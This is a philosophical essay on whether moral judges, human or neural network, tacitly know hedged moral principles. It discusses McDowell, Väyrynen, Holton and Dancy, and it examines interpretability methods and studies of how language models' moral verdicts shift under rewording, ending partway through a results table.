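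Shaun Nichols's statistical account of how children learn rules weakens the charge of guesswork. But the child in his account needs candidate rules to compare before she can use any evidence. The file-number principle about lies fits her examples as well as the ordinary one does, yet she never considers it. A shared human sense of what is similar to what could plausibly explain why, so the two accounts complement each other here.

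The argument from learning is stronger as a claim about the learner's verdicts than as a claim about morality. Something in Ines's finite brain takes her from the description of a case to a verdict, so her verdicts depend in some way on what she reads in the files, even if the moral truth follows no pattern. But a full account of that dependence might be as long as an account of her whole brain. Particularists and generalists agree that a vast catalogue pairing every possible non-moral situation with its moral status wouldn't count as a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and wouldn't explain anything. Ines's learning from finitely many cases therefore shows that her verdicts have causes, but not that the causes are few enough, or shared widely enough, to amount to a principle.

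### Two essays in one book

*Wittgenstein*, a collection of essays on following a rule (Holtzman and Leich 1981), contains both Evans's essay on tacit knowledge and McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. The two essays seem to conflict, since Evans wanted theorists to find the inner states behind a person's judgments and McDowell distrusted inner mechanisms.

Much of the conflict between McDowell's argument and the account given by Evans and Davies is only apparent. McDowell rejected the idea of a mechanism that guarantees correct answers and for which those answers are the only evidence. The states that Evans and Davies describe do not guarantee correct answers, since a speaker can lose or change them. The pattern of judgments that a person loses or revises together also provides further evidence for these states. That evidence is also finite, but so is the evidence for any physiological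 mechanism.

McDowell also objected to picturing a good person as deducing her verdicts from a general premise. Tacit knowledge of a principle doesn't require such deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about logic, where we can credit someone with grasping a rule of inference without supposing that she uses it as a premise.

McDowell too must attribute some lasting state to the virtuous person. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, discusses the worry that accounts of moral perception leave a person with only a series of separate perceptions, each of which guides her in one case and no other. Smith doesn't think particularists are committed to this, and McDowell certainly wasn't, since he described virtue as a single complex sensitivity that a person acquires through training and brings to every case. It is fair to ask what this sensitivity consists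 of and whether it has parts.

McDowell denied that a fully kind person has a separate sensitivity for kindness. A kind person has to recognise when sparing one man's feelings would violate somebody else's rights, so her kindness includes a sense of fairness. He concluded that nobody can fully possess one virtue without possessing them all. If so, no state could produce a perfectly good person's verdicts on kindness and no other verdicts. But he was describing complete virtue, and Ines may well be a less unified judge, with one state for lies and another for humiliation.

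McDowell also rejected the idea that a virtuous person weighs reasons as Ines does. He thought that when courage calls for a courageous person to stay, the danger is silenced rather than outweighed, meaning she no longer sees it as any reason to run away. The criterion can allow for this, since the test that separated Ines from the judge for whom saving a life settles the matter would also separate weighing from silencing.

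McDowell's account of how one reason silences another is harder to accommodate. In his example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends explains why she goes, but other concerns might have applied that evening, and on McDowell's view no ranking fixed in advance determines which she should act on. She sees one fact about the situation as the one that matters. An investigator might find the separate states behind her concern for friends and her concern for keeping promises, and still be unable to write down how she chooses between them. The mirror constraint compares causes with the derivations of a theory. If McDowell is right, no theory derives her final verdicts, so the constraint can apply at most to the separate concerns that go into them.

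## Whether a particularist's moral sensitivity is tacit knowledge of hedged principles

Even if nobody can write down how a good judge chooses between her concerns, each concern might still follow a principle of its own. Concern for promises is a useful test, because a promise sometimes counts for nothing and a skilled judge notices when. Suppose three more complaints reach the panel:

- Leo promised a neighbour his parking space for the summer because she asked him nicely. Then he kept it for himself.
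- Sam promised a neighbour his parking space because the neighbour threatened to smash his windows. He kept it for himself too.
- Carl was on his way downstairs to beat up another tenant. Two men blocked the stairs and threatened to hit him unless he promised to stay at his sister's until Monday. He went, but he came home on Sunday, perfectly calm.

Ines thinks Leo's promise was a reason to give up the space and Sam's was no reason at all. She thinks Carl's promise was a reason to stay away until Monday, although he also made it under threat. Sam owes nobody anything, unlike the man who broke his promise to let in the plumber. That man probably owed somebody an apology, because his promise was only outweighed.

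A particularist may say that Ines just sees when a promise matters. A generalist can reply that she is following a hedged principle, which allows for cases where a promise doesn't matter. On this view, when she notices that Sam's promise doesn't count, she is applying her principle, not departing from it. To assess this proposal, we need to know what the principle is.

### What the hedge could be

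One could hedge a principle by listing its exceptions. For example, *Reasons and Moral Principles* (Väyrynen 2018) discusses the principle that a promise is a reason to do as one promised unless one gave it under deception or duress. But Carl's case requires an exception to that exception, and the list would probably need many more entries. Several philosophers have tried to replace the list with a general condition.

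Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, makes the exceptions depend on why promises matter in the first place. His general formula is that anything with feature G has moral property M, provided that it has "the designated normative basis of G's contribution to M". The normative basis is whatever makes G count. For promises, the principle becomes:

> Having promised to do something is always a reason to do it, provided that the act has the property that makes promises count.

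The formula leaves this property for moral theory to specify. One theory might be that promises count because keeping them maintains a practice that benefits everyone, and another that they count because the other person is entitled to rely on them. On the second theory, Leo's neighbour was entitled to rely on his promise, but Sam's neighbour was not, because he got the promise by threatening Sam. The men on the stairs threatened Carl too, but they did him no wrong, so they were entitled to rely on his promise. The same property explains why Leo's promise counts and, by its absence, why Sam's doesn't.

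The two theories can disagree. Suppose a woman alone with a dying friend promises to burn his letters unread, and nobody else will ever know whether she does. Reading them would not damage the practice of promising, but he was entitled to rely on her. Two people could therefore accept Väyrynen's formula and still reach different verdicts about the letters.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's default principles refer to whatever might stop a promise from counting. In this form, the principle is roughly:

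> If someone has promised to do something, and no other feature of the situation explains why that isn't a reason to do it, then it is a reason to do it.

The neighbour's threat explains why Sam's promise is no reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKeever and Ridge think that knowing the right answer in a particular case presupposes only default principles like this one. Only their person of practical wisdom needs principles without exceptions. Those principles would have to specify everything that can stop a promise from counting, so the list must be finite. Väyrynen reports that they defend this by arguing that people with limited minds couldn't reliably judge whether a reason holds if there were infinitely many things to check. But knowing that a reason holds may not require ruling out everything that could have defeated it. Ines can know that Leo should have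 given up the space without checking whether somebody had hypnotised him.

Holton's version concerns the overall verdict instead of a single reason:

> If someone has promised to do something, and that's it, then he ought to do it.

"That's it" means that no other true principle supersedes this one given the facts of the case. A superseding principle has a more specific condition and gives a different verdict. One such principle is that if someone has promised something under threat, and that's it, he needn't do it. A more specific principle about threats that prevent a crime supersedes that one in Carl's case.

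Holton added the clause to solve a problem in logic. If a conclusion follows deductively from some premises, it still follows when we add another premise. But "Sam promised" seems to support "Sam ought to do it" only until we add that his neighbour threatened him. With the clause, the argument about Sam is valid but has a false premise, because the promise was not the only relevant fact. Cullity and Holton compare moral principles with arithmetic, where no finite set of axioms yields every truth, although each truth follows from some set. Holton thought every true moral verdict might similarly follow from some true principles and the facts, even though no finite set of principles yields them all. But he gave these principles only a small role in discovering what to do, because a judge never knows which set to start with. He thought they mainly help us justify verdicts, so the claim that they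 produce Ines's verdicts goes further than his.

In Mark Lance and Margaret Little's version, the hedge refers to privileged conditions:

> In privileged conditions, having promised to do something is a reason to do it.

Privileged conditions need not be the most common ones. If most promises in a violent town were like Sam's, people could still understand what was wrong with them by comparing them with Leo's. On this view, Leo's case is basic, and we explain Sam's as a departure from it. Väyrynen objects that we may also need to explain why promises count in the basic case. If the explanation is that Leo's neighbour was entitled to rely on him, it also explains Sam's case, and the principle could refer directly to that entitlement.

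In *Moral Principles as Generics*, Ravi Thakral offers a looser account. *Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) treats moral principles as generic statements, like "Tigers are striped". The principle about promises is then just the everyday one:

> If you make a promise, you should keep it.

Generic statements can be true despite exceptions, and they don't indicate how many there are. People accept "Ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks carry it, but not "Books are paperbacks", although most books are. Thakral concludes that generic principles are a poor basis for verdicts on particular acts, though they may be important in learning and teaching morality. Ines might teach a child the generic principle about promises, but it probably doesn't guide her own judgments, because it is true whether or not Sam's promise counts and so can't explain why she treats his case differently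 from Leo's.

### Principles built into the mind

Ines doesn't have to think of any of these principles when she reads a file. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons proposed that a principle can shape someone's verdicts without her representing it, even unconsciously. They distinguish what a mind represents at a given moment from the information in its standing structure, which they call morphological content. A principle belongs to this content if the structure of the mind disposes it to move between its states in ways that fit the principle. Ines represents Sam's promise and his neighbour's threat, and then the verdict, while the principle is contained in how her mind moves from those facts to the verdict.

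Horgan and Timmons used this idea to answer the suggestion, familiar from Haidt's experiments, that people invent their reasons after judging. A woman who mentions a threat only when asked about Sam may be right about what moved her, although she had no principle about threats in mind at the time. Their account allows her explanation to be true but gives no evidence that it is.

Morphological content is close to tacit knowledge in the Evans and Davies sense, since Syst's wiring also works without a text. But a judge who had memorised a ruling for every file would also move from facts to verdicts in ways that fit the principle. To attribute a particular principle to Ines, Horgan and Timmons therefore need Evans's requirement of a single underlying state. With it, their account explains how she could have a hedged principle she never thinks about, which is what the generalist needs.

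### Dancy's replies

Against the generalist, Jonathan Dancy suspects that the hedge is trivial and regards the ability to tell when a reason holds as basic. He once described the virtuous person as having a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particularists think principles are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

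A hedge is trivial if the principle amounts to "promises count, except when they don't". We can test for this by replacing promises with something irrelevant. "Wearing blue shoelaces is a reason to give up your parking space, except when it isn't" is true, so the hedge makes the statement empty. But the corresponding default principle is false. In an ordinary situation, no other feature is needed to explain why blue shoelaces aren't a reason, so the principle would wrongly make them one. Väyrynen's formula also fails for shoelaces, because no property makes them count. Both versions therefore imply that promises are the kind of thing that can matter.

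That is not enough to explain Ines's verdicts. She could believe that promises count whenever they have the property that makes them count without having any idea what that property is, and the belief would give her no way to tell Sam's case from Leo's. Dancy's charge of triviality is a good objection to using Väyrynen's bare formula as an account of what Ines knows, though it is unfair to the formula as an account of what principles are like. To explain her verdicts, the generalist has to say what Ines takes the property to be, for instance that the other person is entitled to rely on the promise.

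Väyrynen answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that people can already tell which cases are exceptions. They agree that killing someone in necessary self-defence is an exception to the wrongness of killing, and that killing someone out of curiosity isn't. This is true, but Dancy can accept it, since he thinks people need no principle to draw that distinction.

The generalist faces the same difficulty when filling in the hedge. Somebody still has to recognise that Sam's neighbour is not entitled to rely on the promise. If Ines recognises this by moral sensitivity, applying the principle seems to require the very sensitivity it was meant to explain. In *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, Gomes (2007) makes a related charge against Holton, whose "That's it" premise he considers viciously circular. The premise might cause trouble because Ines may already need to know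 that Leo ought to keep his promise in order to know that nothing supersedes the principle about promises in his case.

Väyrynen also allows that the property in the hedge may have exceptions. In his example, lying might be wrong because it undermines people's autonomy, but someone might deserve to have their autonomy undermined. Similarly, a person might be entitled to rely on a promise that, for some further reason, has no moral force. A second hedge could cover such cases, but Ines would then need to recognise when it applied.

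Tacit knowledge of a principle doesn't have to replace Ines's sensitivity. If it did, these points would be decisive. Syst's rule for a letter doesn't explain how she recognises the letter on the page, and she doesn't need a further rule for applying it. At some point her brain just responds to the shape, and Ines could respond to entitlement in the same way. The criterion concerns the structure of Ines's sensitivity, in particular whether one part of it is a common cause of her verdicts on promises.

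An investigator can ask whether that part responds to anything besides promises. If Ines has a general sense of when people are entitled to rely on one another, it should also affect what she thinks about invitations, advice and borrowed tools. The investigator could then describe what she responds to without merely saying "promises that count". If instead the only thing connecting her verdicts on promises is a sense of what matters in the case at hand, and that sense works the same way for jokes, pleasures and debts, then no state of hers corresponds to a principle about promises, and Dancy's description fits her well.

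Holism alone doesn't determine which description is right. As Holton points out, the same alkaline material can help or harm a compost heap, but a few principles about what the worms need explain when it helps and when it harms. He thinks particularists must also claim that there are infinitely many moral considerations. If there are, no judge could have a separate state for each, but a single state could still respond to some general condition that many of them affect.

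### Two judges

Karin and Bruno have both worked through 200 files about promises, including those on Leo, Sam and Carl, and they agree about every one.

Karin has a state that responds to whether one person is entitled to rely on another's promise and, if so, makes the promise count. The state counts in favour of keeping the promise in Leo's and Carl's cases. It contributes nothing in Sam's case or when a neighbour obtains a promise by lying.

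Bruno has one state that makes every promise count. A second state cancels the first one's effect if the person promised under threat, and a third cancels it if the person was tricked. A fourth state switches off the second if the threat was meant to prevent a crime. On Sam's file, the first state counts the promise and the second cancels it. On Carl's file, the fourth state switches off the second, so the threat doesn't cancel the promise.

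Only Karin tacitly knows the hedged principle that promises count when the other person is entitled to rely on them. In a theory with that principle, the derivations of the verdicts on Leo, Sam and Carl all use the same statement about entitlement. The mirror constraint then requires one state that helps to cause all three verdicts and accounts for the difference between them. Bruno's first state is active in all three cases, but it responds in the same way to each, and separate states account for the difference between his verdicts.

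Bruno still tacitly knows the plain contributory principle that promises count, along with two exceptions and an exception to one of them. He is like someone with one state for lies in the grid of 25 cases and another that cancels it for a bluff at cards. Holton's series of principles, in which the more specific ones supersede the others, would describe Bruno better than Karin, while Väyrynen's version, with entitlement filled in, describes Karin. The two versions imply the same verdicts on these files but different causes for them, so they aren't interchangeable as accounts of what a judge tacitly knows.

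A particularist could object that Karin has no principle, only a fine sensitivity to entitlement. Väyrynen notes that particularists can accept his account of exceptions, because it doesn't require moral principles. But under the Evans and Davies criterion, having a sensitivity in this form is tacitly knowing the principle. A particularist who calls it a sensitivity makes a different claim about Karin only if she denies that one state underlies Karin's verdicts.

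### How to tell them apart

The 200 files don't distinguish Karin from Bruno, but new kinds of exception might. Suppose a woman lying in the dark whispers "You can have my car tomorrow" to the lodger, thinking he is her husband. There was no threat and no trick. Karin should give the promise no weight the first time she reads the file, because the lodger isn't entitled to rely on words meant for someone else. Bruno should count it until he acquires a fifth state. One such case proves little, since Bruno might discount the promise by analogy with a trick. If Karin handled a dozen unrelated cases correctly, it would be harder to believe that she had a separate state for each exception.

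Cases that put familiar features in unfamiliar roles would also help. Suppose a man's brother threatens to hit him unless he promises a neighbour that he will feed her cat. He promises, and the neighbour, who doesn't know about the threat, goes on holiday. Bruno's second state would cancel the promise because the man made it under threat, so Bruno would say it doesn't count. Karin would say it counts, since the neighbour did nothing wrong and is entitled to rely on it. If they both say it counts, Bruno may have a state that responds only to threats from the person who receives the promise, and an investigator would have to vary the cases further.

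If Bruno had seen enough files, he might have accumulated exceptions that covered every case anyone could think of. An investigator would then need evidence about how his verdicts change. Suppose a friend persuades both judges that a promise made under threat is still binding. Bruno can accept this by dropping his second state. Sam's promise then counts, but promises obtained by trickery still don't. Karin has to change her view of what entitles people to rely on a promise. If she decides that it doesn't matter how they obtained it, her verdicts on trickery should change too, although the friend never mentioned trickery.

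The friend's argument has to be only about threats, because a general speech about honour could change all of Bruno's states at once. Even then, Bruno might reason from threats to tricks by analogy, and Karin might treat threats as a special case. If Karin did this, part of her knowledge would become list-like, as Bruno's is. The investigator should therefore test both soon afterwards, on cases that don't resemble Sam's, and look for changes that neither expected.

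Losing a state could distinguish Bruno from Karin more clearly. If an injury destroyed Bruno's second state, he would hold Sam to his promise but judge Leo as before. Karin has no state whose loss would have that effect. If she lost her state for entitlement, Leo's promise would stop counting along with the rest. An investigator who saw Bruno's pattern in a patient would have to check that the patient could still understand the file. A patient who no longer noticed that the neighbour had frightened Sam might have lost an ability to recognise threats rather than a moral exception, and Karin could lose that ability too.

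Asking the judges to state their principle would probably help least. *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (Lerner and Leslie 2013) reviews evidence that people accept false universal statements, such as "All ducks lay eggs", when the corresponding generic statement, "Ducks lay eggs", is true. In one experiment, four-year-olds saw pictures of eight invented animals called gorps, six with curly hair and two without. On 21% of trials they agreed that all the gorps in front of them had curly hair, but on 51% they agreed that all gorps have curly hair. Adults didn't make this mistake with the gorps, but Lerner and Leslie argue that they make a similar one about morality, and accept "Lying is always wrong" because they confuse it with "Lying is wrong". If they are right, Karin and Bruno might both tell an investigator that people must always keep their promises, and then both decide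 that Sam was free to keep his parking space.

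## Whether a neural network can meet the criterion

An investigator who wonders whether someone judges as Karin does or as Bruno does can't switch off one of that person's states to find out. She can read and change every number inside an artificial neural network, so she can run the tests of loss and revision on it directly. It is less clear that a network has the kind of states those tests are meant to detect, and Davies himself doubted that it does.

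### From numbers to verdicts

A neural network consists of units, each holding a number, and connections between them. Each connection has a weight, which determines how strongly one unit affects another. To find a unit's value, the computer multiplies the value of each unit feeding into it by the weight of the connection, and adds up the results. (Most networks then put the total through a further step, such as turning negative totals into zero. Without it, extra layers of units would add nothing.)

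A network for the panel's 25 cases could have ten input units, one for each act and each circumstance, and one output unit for the score. The connection from the lying unit has a weight of 4, and the one from the small-gain unit has a weight of 1. When those two units have the value 1 and the other eight have the value 0, the output is 4 + 1 = 5, which is Ines's score for a lie told for a small gain. This "adding network" satisfies the mirror constraint, because one connection helps produce all five scores for lying.

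We could also build a "list network" with 25 more units between the inputs and the output. Each turns on for just one case, and the weight of its connection to the output is that case's score. The two networks give the same 25 scores.

A training program, rather than an engineer, usually sets a network's weights. It starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. The units between input and output, called hidden units, seldom represent one concept each. In a distributed representation, a pattern of values across many units might represent the concept of lying, and each of those units also belongs to the patterns for many other concepts.

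Large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits a text into words or parts of words and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. In the attention layer, each word's vector takes in information from earlier words, so the vector for "it" can pick up information about a parcel mentioned two sentences before. The other layer, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a plain network of units that processes each vector separately. After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In its basic training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and nobody gives it rules.

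### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 Davies set three conditions for saying that a network tacitly knows a rule. Semantic description requires that the network's inputs and outputs represent something, as an output of 5 represents a moderate wrong. Causal systematicity, which applies the mirror constraint to networks, requires that one mechanism be at work in all the input-output pairs that share a pattern. Syntactic structure requires that inputs with the same meaning also share a physical property, and that this property activate the mechanism. ("Syntactic" does not refer to grammar here.) In the adding network, all cases of lying share the property that the lying unit has the value 1.

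Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the last condition because, as the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky observed, such a network encodes the same content differently in different contexts. In Budding's example, the patterns for coffee in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" are similar but not identical. If the patterns for a lie to a patient and a lie to an insurer are also only similar, they may share no single property that could set off the same mechanism. Davies concluded that describing these networks as tacitly knowing rules is at best approximately true.

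Smolensky compared the rules to Newton's physics, a good approximation to a deeper theory. As *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes this view, the rules fit an idealised part of what the network does, but the network doesn't know them, even tacitly. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which a second system, or a second aspect of the same system, does embody the rules.

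A condition that strict might also rule out tacit knowledge in people, since Ines's brain is unlikely to be in exactly the same state whenever she reads about a lie. Davies answered that human thought is causally systematic and therefore needs a "language of thought", made up of internal symbols that stay the same from one thought to another. But someone who doubts that such symbols exist could just as well conclude that the condition is too strict.

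The philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected in 1998 that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables, which have a separate entry for each input. This grouping seems wrong, because a trained network often handles new cases well, while a table has no answer for a case that isn't in it. Schröder also denied that Davies's notion of a syntactic property was strong enough to establish a language of thought. He proposed a modified reading of causal systematicity and connected it with the idea that one physical structure can be the basis of several dispositions. (The structure of copper, for example, makes it conduct both heat and electricity.) He held that a rule might be psychologically real even if it has no effects of its own.

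This amendment would let distributed networks meet the criterion, but if one structure can be the basis of every rule a network conforms to, a theorist can no longer distinguish Karin from Bruno by asking which state causes which verdicts. It seems better to keep Davies's criterion and allow networks to meet it to different degrees. A network whose verdicts on lies have largely the same causes would then be closer to the adding network than to the list network, even if its patterns for lying are never exactly the same twice.

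### Guarini's experiments with Jack and Jill

Jackson, Pettit and Smith asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without a pattern to learn, and Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how. Guarini followed up by training networks on moral cases. The networks were tiny by present standards, but the work remains a rare attempt to settle a dispute about moral principles by building a model.

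The network Guarini reported on in 2013 had eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. Another 24 units kept a copy of the hidden units' values, which gave the network a short memory. In each case, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die. Guarini used six motives and eight consequences, and he fed in each case one phrase at a time (Jill, kills, Jack, and so on). The target output was 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Training worked far better when the network had to classify each case as the phrases arrived than when it had to classify the case only at the end.

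Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. One of his topics came from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagined waking up to find that kidnappers had connected a sick violinist to your kidneys. He trained the network to classify letting another person die to escape such a burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. After training on four cases of each kind, the network classified all 66 test cases, 33 of each kind, in line with its training.

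He then tested how each feature contributed to the classifications. The network had never been given a bare case such as "Jack kills Jill", but it classified that as impermissible. When he replaced the action with a meaningless input and kept only the freedom from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. This suggests that killing counted against an act, that freedom from a burden counted in its favour, and that killing carried more weight.

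Guarini treated the values of the 24 hidden units for each case as a point in a space, so that cases with similar values lie close together. Along the direction in which the cases varied most, permissible cases lay on one side and impermissible ones on the other. Killing or acting from revenge generally moved a case one way, and self-defence or relieving extreme suffering moved it the other way. Surprisingly, the network's final answer for a case of killing to get free of a burden was "impermissible", even though the case lay closer to the permissible group by a measure that allows for each group's spread. Guarini's explanation was that freedom from the burden outweighs killing among the hidden units, but killing outweighs it at the output.

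He concluded that contributory principles, implicit in the network's weights, described it better than the more extreme kinds of holism did. If killing to get free of a burden counted only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why killing and freedom each affect the verdicts in other cases in a regular way. And if no feature had even a default tendency to count for or against an act, a judge would have to store every case separately and could never judge a new one. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises similar doubts about Dancy's suggestion, using the idea of a surveyable standard, meaning one of limited length and complexity.

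Guarini left room for a view between generalism and particularism. On this view, features might have strong tendencies that a mathematician could describe, but the list of conditions that strengthen, weaken or cancel them would be too long for anyone to use in reasoning. Someone with a neural network that worked this way could tacitly know contributory principles that nobody could write down in full.

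The experiments are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than for this possibility. Guarini changed the inputs and observed where the cases fell, but the criterion is about what happens when an internal state changes. He could have pushed the hidden units a little way along the killing direction and checked whether all the verdicts on killing became harsher. His design also gave the network a head start on Davies's condition of syntactic structure, because the input for "kills" was the same in every case. Someone reading a newspaper has to recognise killing under many descriptions. (His earlier simulations had already suggested that getting a network to reclassify cases is harder than getting it to classify them, which matters if revision is the best test.)

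Later work on small moral networks has used transformers. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra trained a two-layer transformer on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare. The model reached 77% accuracy, and they traced its biases to distinct stages of its processing.

### Budding's weaker condition

Budding argues that large language models can have tacit knowledge if we relax the condition of syntactic structure. Under the relaxed condition, inputs with similar meanings need only have vectors that are close together, rather than share an identical property, because closeness can cause the same mechanism to process them. Training tends to give words with similar meanings nearby vectors, since such words occur in similar contexts.

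The coffee example is less of a problem for a transformer than for the networks Davies had in mind. In the usual design, a word starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, and only the later layers adjust it to the context. Budding's weaker condition is needed mainly for different words with the same meaning, such as "lied" and "told a fib". But the closeness of two vectors is a rough guide to meaning. "Permitted" and "forbidden" also occur in similar contexts, so their vectors may be close too, and a model that processed them in the same way would make poor judgments. Closeness also doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism, since a reader who had memorised 125 strings could pronounce a new one by finding the nearest string on her list.

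So the argument depends on evidence that similar inputs have a common cause, which Budding takes from a study of factual rather than moral knowledge. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They scrambled the model's internal values until it no longer answered correctly, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring values in certain MLP layers in the middle of the model had a large effect. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers work like an index, in which the pattern for "Eiffel Tower" calls up a pattern for the tower's properties.

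They then rewrote one entry so that the pattern for "Eiffel Tower" would retrieve Rome. If the entry is a causal common factor for all the model's outputs about the tower's location, the change should affect other wordings of the question but not answers about other buildings. In their main test of such edits, on a version of GPT-2, the new answer became more probable than the old one for about 96% of paraphrases, which was their score for generalization. Their score for specificity was how often the original answer remained the more probable one for similar subjects. It was about 75%, compared with about 78% for the unedited model, so the edits did little harm. Both scores only compare two answers, so an edit would count as a success even if the model gave Rome a probability of 2% and Paris 1%.

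Budding calls this compelling but preliminary evidence that an MLP entry is a causal common factor, and notes an important criticism. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that editing other layers could work about as well as editing the layers where the fact seemed to be stored. A successful edit therefore doesn't establish that the original fact was stored at the edited location, since the edit may override a fact stored elsewhere.

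Later studies also tested whether models could use an edited fact to answer related questions. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that edited models could repeat the new fact but often failed questions that combined it with another one. A model might name the new prime minister, then give the old one's wife when asked who the prime minister is married to. Cohen and colleagues (2023) reported similar failures, and found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the editing methods they tried. These results suggest that an edit often changes one route to an answer and leaves others as they were. However, the models tested are now several generations old, and a failed edit may show only that the editing method is crude.

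Even a perfect edit of this kind would not show that a model has a moral principle. The location of the Eiffel Tower is a single fact, however it is phrased. In Evans's terms, a model that stored "Fa" once and recognised it in ten phrasings would still have only an entry on a list. To show that a model has a principle about lying, an investigator would have to make a change that shifts its verdicts across different cases, such as lies to patients, insurers and violent ex-husbands.

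### Swapping states between cases

Causal abstraction, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks from 2021 onwards, comes closer to what the mirror constraint requires. The investigator begins with a theory, written as a small set of variables and the steps that connect them, and maps each variable to some part of the network's internal state. She runs the network on two inputs, copies the part that corresponds to one variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the theory predicts. The network's score is the share of swaps for which the prediction is correct.

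For Ines's grid, the theory has one variable for the act, one for the circumstance and a rule that adds them. Suppose a network gives 5 to lying for a small gain (4 + 1) and −2 to injuring someone to save a life (7 − 9). The investigator copies the network's state for the act from the injuring case into the lying case. If the theory describes the causes correctly, the network should now combine injuring with small gain and give 7 + 1 = 8, a score that neither original case received.

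There are 400 ways to pick a case and a donor that differ in both act and circumstance. In the adding network, the investigator copies the five input units for acts, and all 400 swaps give the predicted score. In the list network, no swap gives the predicted score, whichever fixed group of the 25 extra units she copies. Depending on the group, the result is the original score, the donor's score, the sum of the two, or no score. The adding network therefore scores 100% and the list network 0%, although they agree on every verdict.

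In real networks, some swaps usually succeed and others fail, and the success rate gives a measure of Davies's "approximately true". Its interpretation depends on which swaps fail. If 40 of the 400 swaps fail and the failures are scattered over the grid, the network may just be noisy. If they all involve consent, the network may have an exception there, in which case the theory needs another axiom.

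The method also applies to Quine's question of whether Ines has one exception for serious harm or two. An investigator could train a network on lies and broken promises, then copy the state for preventing harm from the case of the plumber and the bleeding stranger into the case of the stolen parcel. If one exception covers both kinds of act, the network should excuse the lie about the parcel. If each kind has its own exception, the copied state should not change how the network judges the lie.

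### When the mapping does the work

The list network scored 0% because the investigator could copy only fixed groups of units. If she could use any mapping, she could define "changing the act from lying to injuring" as switching off whichever lying unit is on and switching on the injuring unit for the same circumstance. All 400 swaps would then come out right, but the network would be unchanged, and the knowledge of which units go together would be in her mapping. She would be matching the units herself, as the tiny clerk matched the entries in the man's hundred compartments.

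Sutter and colleagues (2025) argued that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any procedure. They obtained perfect matching scores even for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

Yet copying fixed groups of units is too strict a test for a distributed representation, in which no group of units is reserved for lying. As a compromise, researchers often swap along fixed directions, adding the same small amounts to many units at once. The list network can pass that test too. To turn lying into injuring, the investigator lowers each of the five lying units by a fifth and raises each of the five injuring units by a fifth. For a lie told for a small gain, this subtracts 2.4, the average score for lying, and adds 5.4, the average score for injuring. The result is 5 − 2.4 + 5.4 = 8, as predicted.

 

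The other 399 swaps also give the right result because Ines's scores are additive, which is a fact about the verdicts and not about how the network produces them. The swap also puts the network into a state that no real case would produce, with ten units partly on or off at once.

Revision still distinguishes the two networks, as it would distinguish Ines from someone with a list. Changing the weight of the lying connection in the adding network changes five scores, but changing the weight of any single connection to the output in the list network changes at most one. So a good result on swaps is more convincing when changes to the weights also have the effects the theory predicts.

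An investigator can also make the swap test harder to pass. She can decide what kind of mapping to allow before she sees any results, fit it on some cases and test it on others, and try the same procedure on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores nearly as well, the score probably comes from the mapping rather than from anything the trained network learned. She should also allow rival theories the same kind of mapping. If a principle about lying scores 90%, that is weak evidence for it if a principle about long words, fitted in the same way, scores 88%.

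## What language models' verdicts show

Ines gives steady verdicts but can't state the principle behind them, whereas a language model can easily state principles that may not govern its verdicts. Asked why it was wrong to keep the neighbour's parcel, a model readily gives a principle about lying, and it can state the principle of double effect just as easily. Its training text contains many statements of both principles, so its ability to state them is poor evidence that either one governs its verdicts. An investigator still has to find out whether the principle it states, or any other, does so.

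Early studies mostly tested whether models' verdicts matched people's. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) review some of this history in *Incoherent by Design?*. The model Delphi learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. Tests from 2022 found that models of the time were bad at judging when a rule has an exception. But agreement with people shows only conformity. More recent studies test whether a model's verdicts agree with one another.

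### One story told in different ways

If a stable principle produces a verdict, changes irrelevant to the principle shouldn't affect the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested language models for this stability with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. Another model then rewrote the posts, and the experimenters varied how they asked for a verdict.

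| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs that did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to the system message, where developers put standing instructions | 22.5% |
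| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

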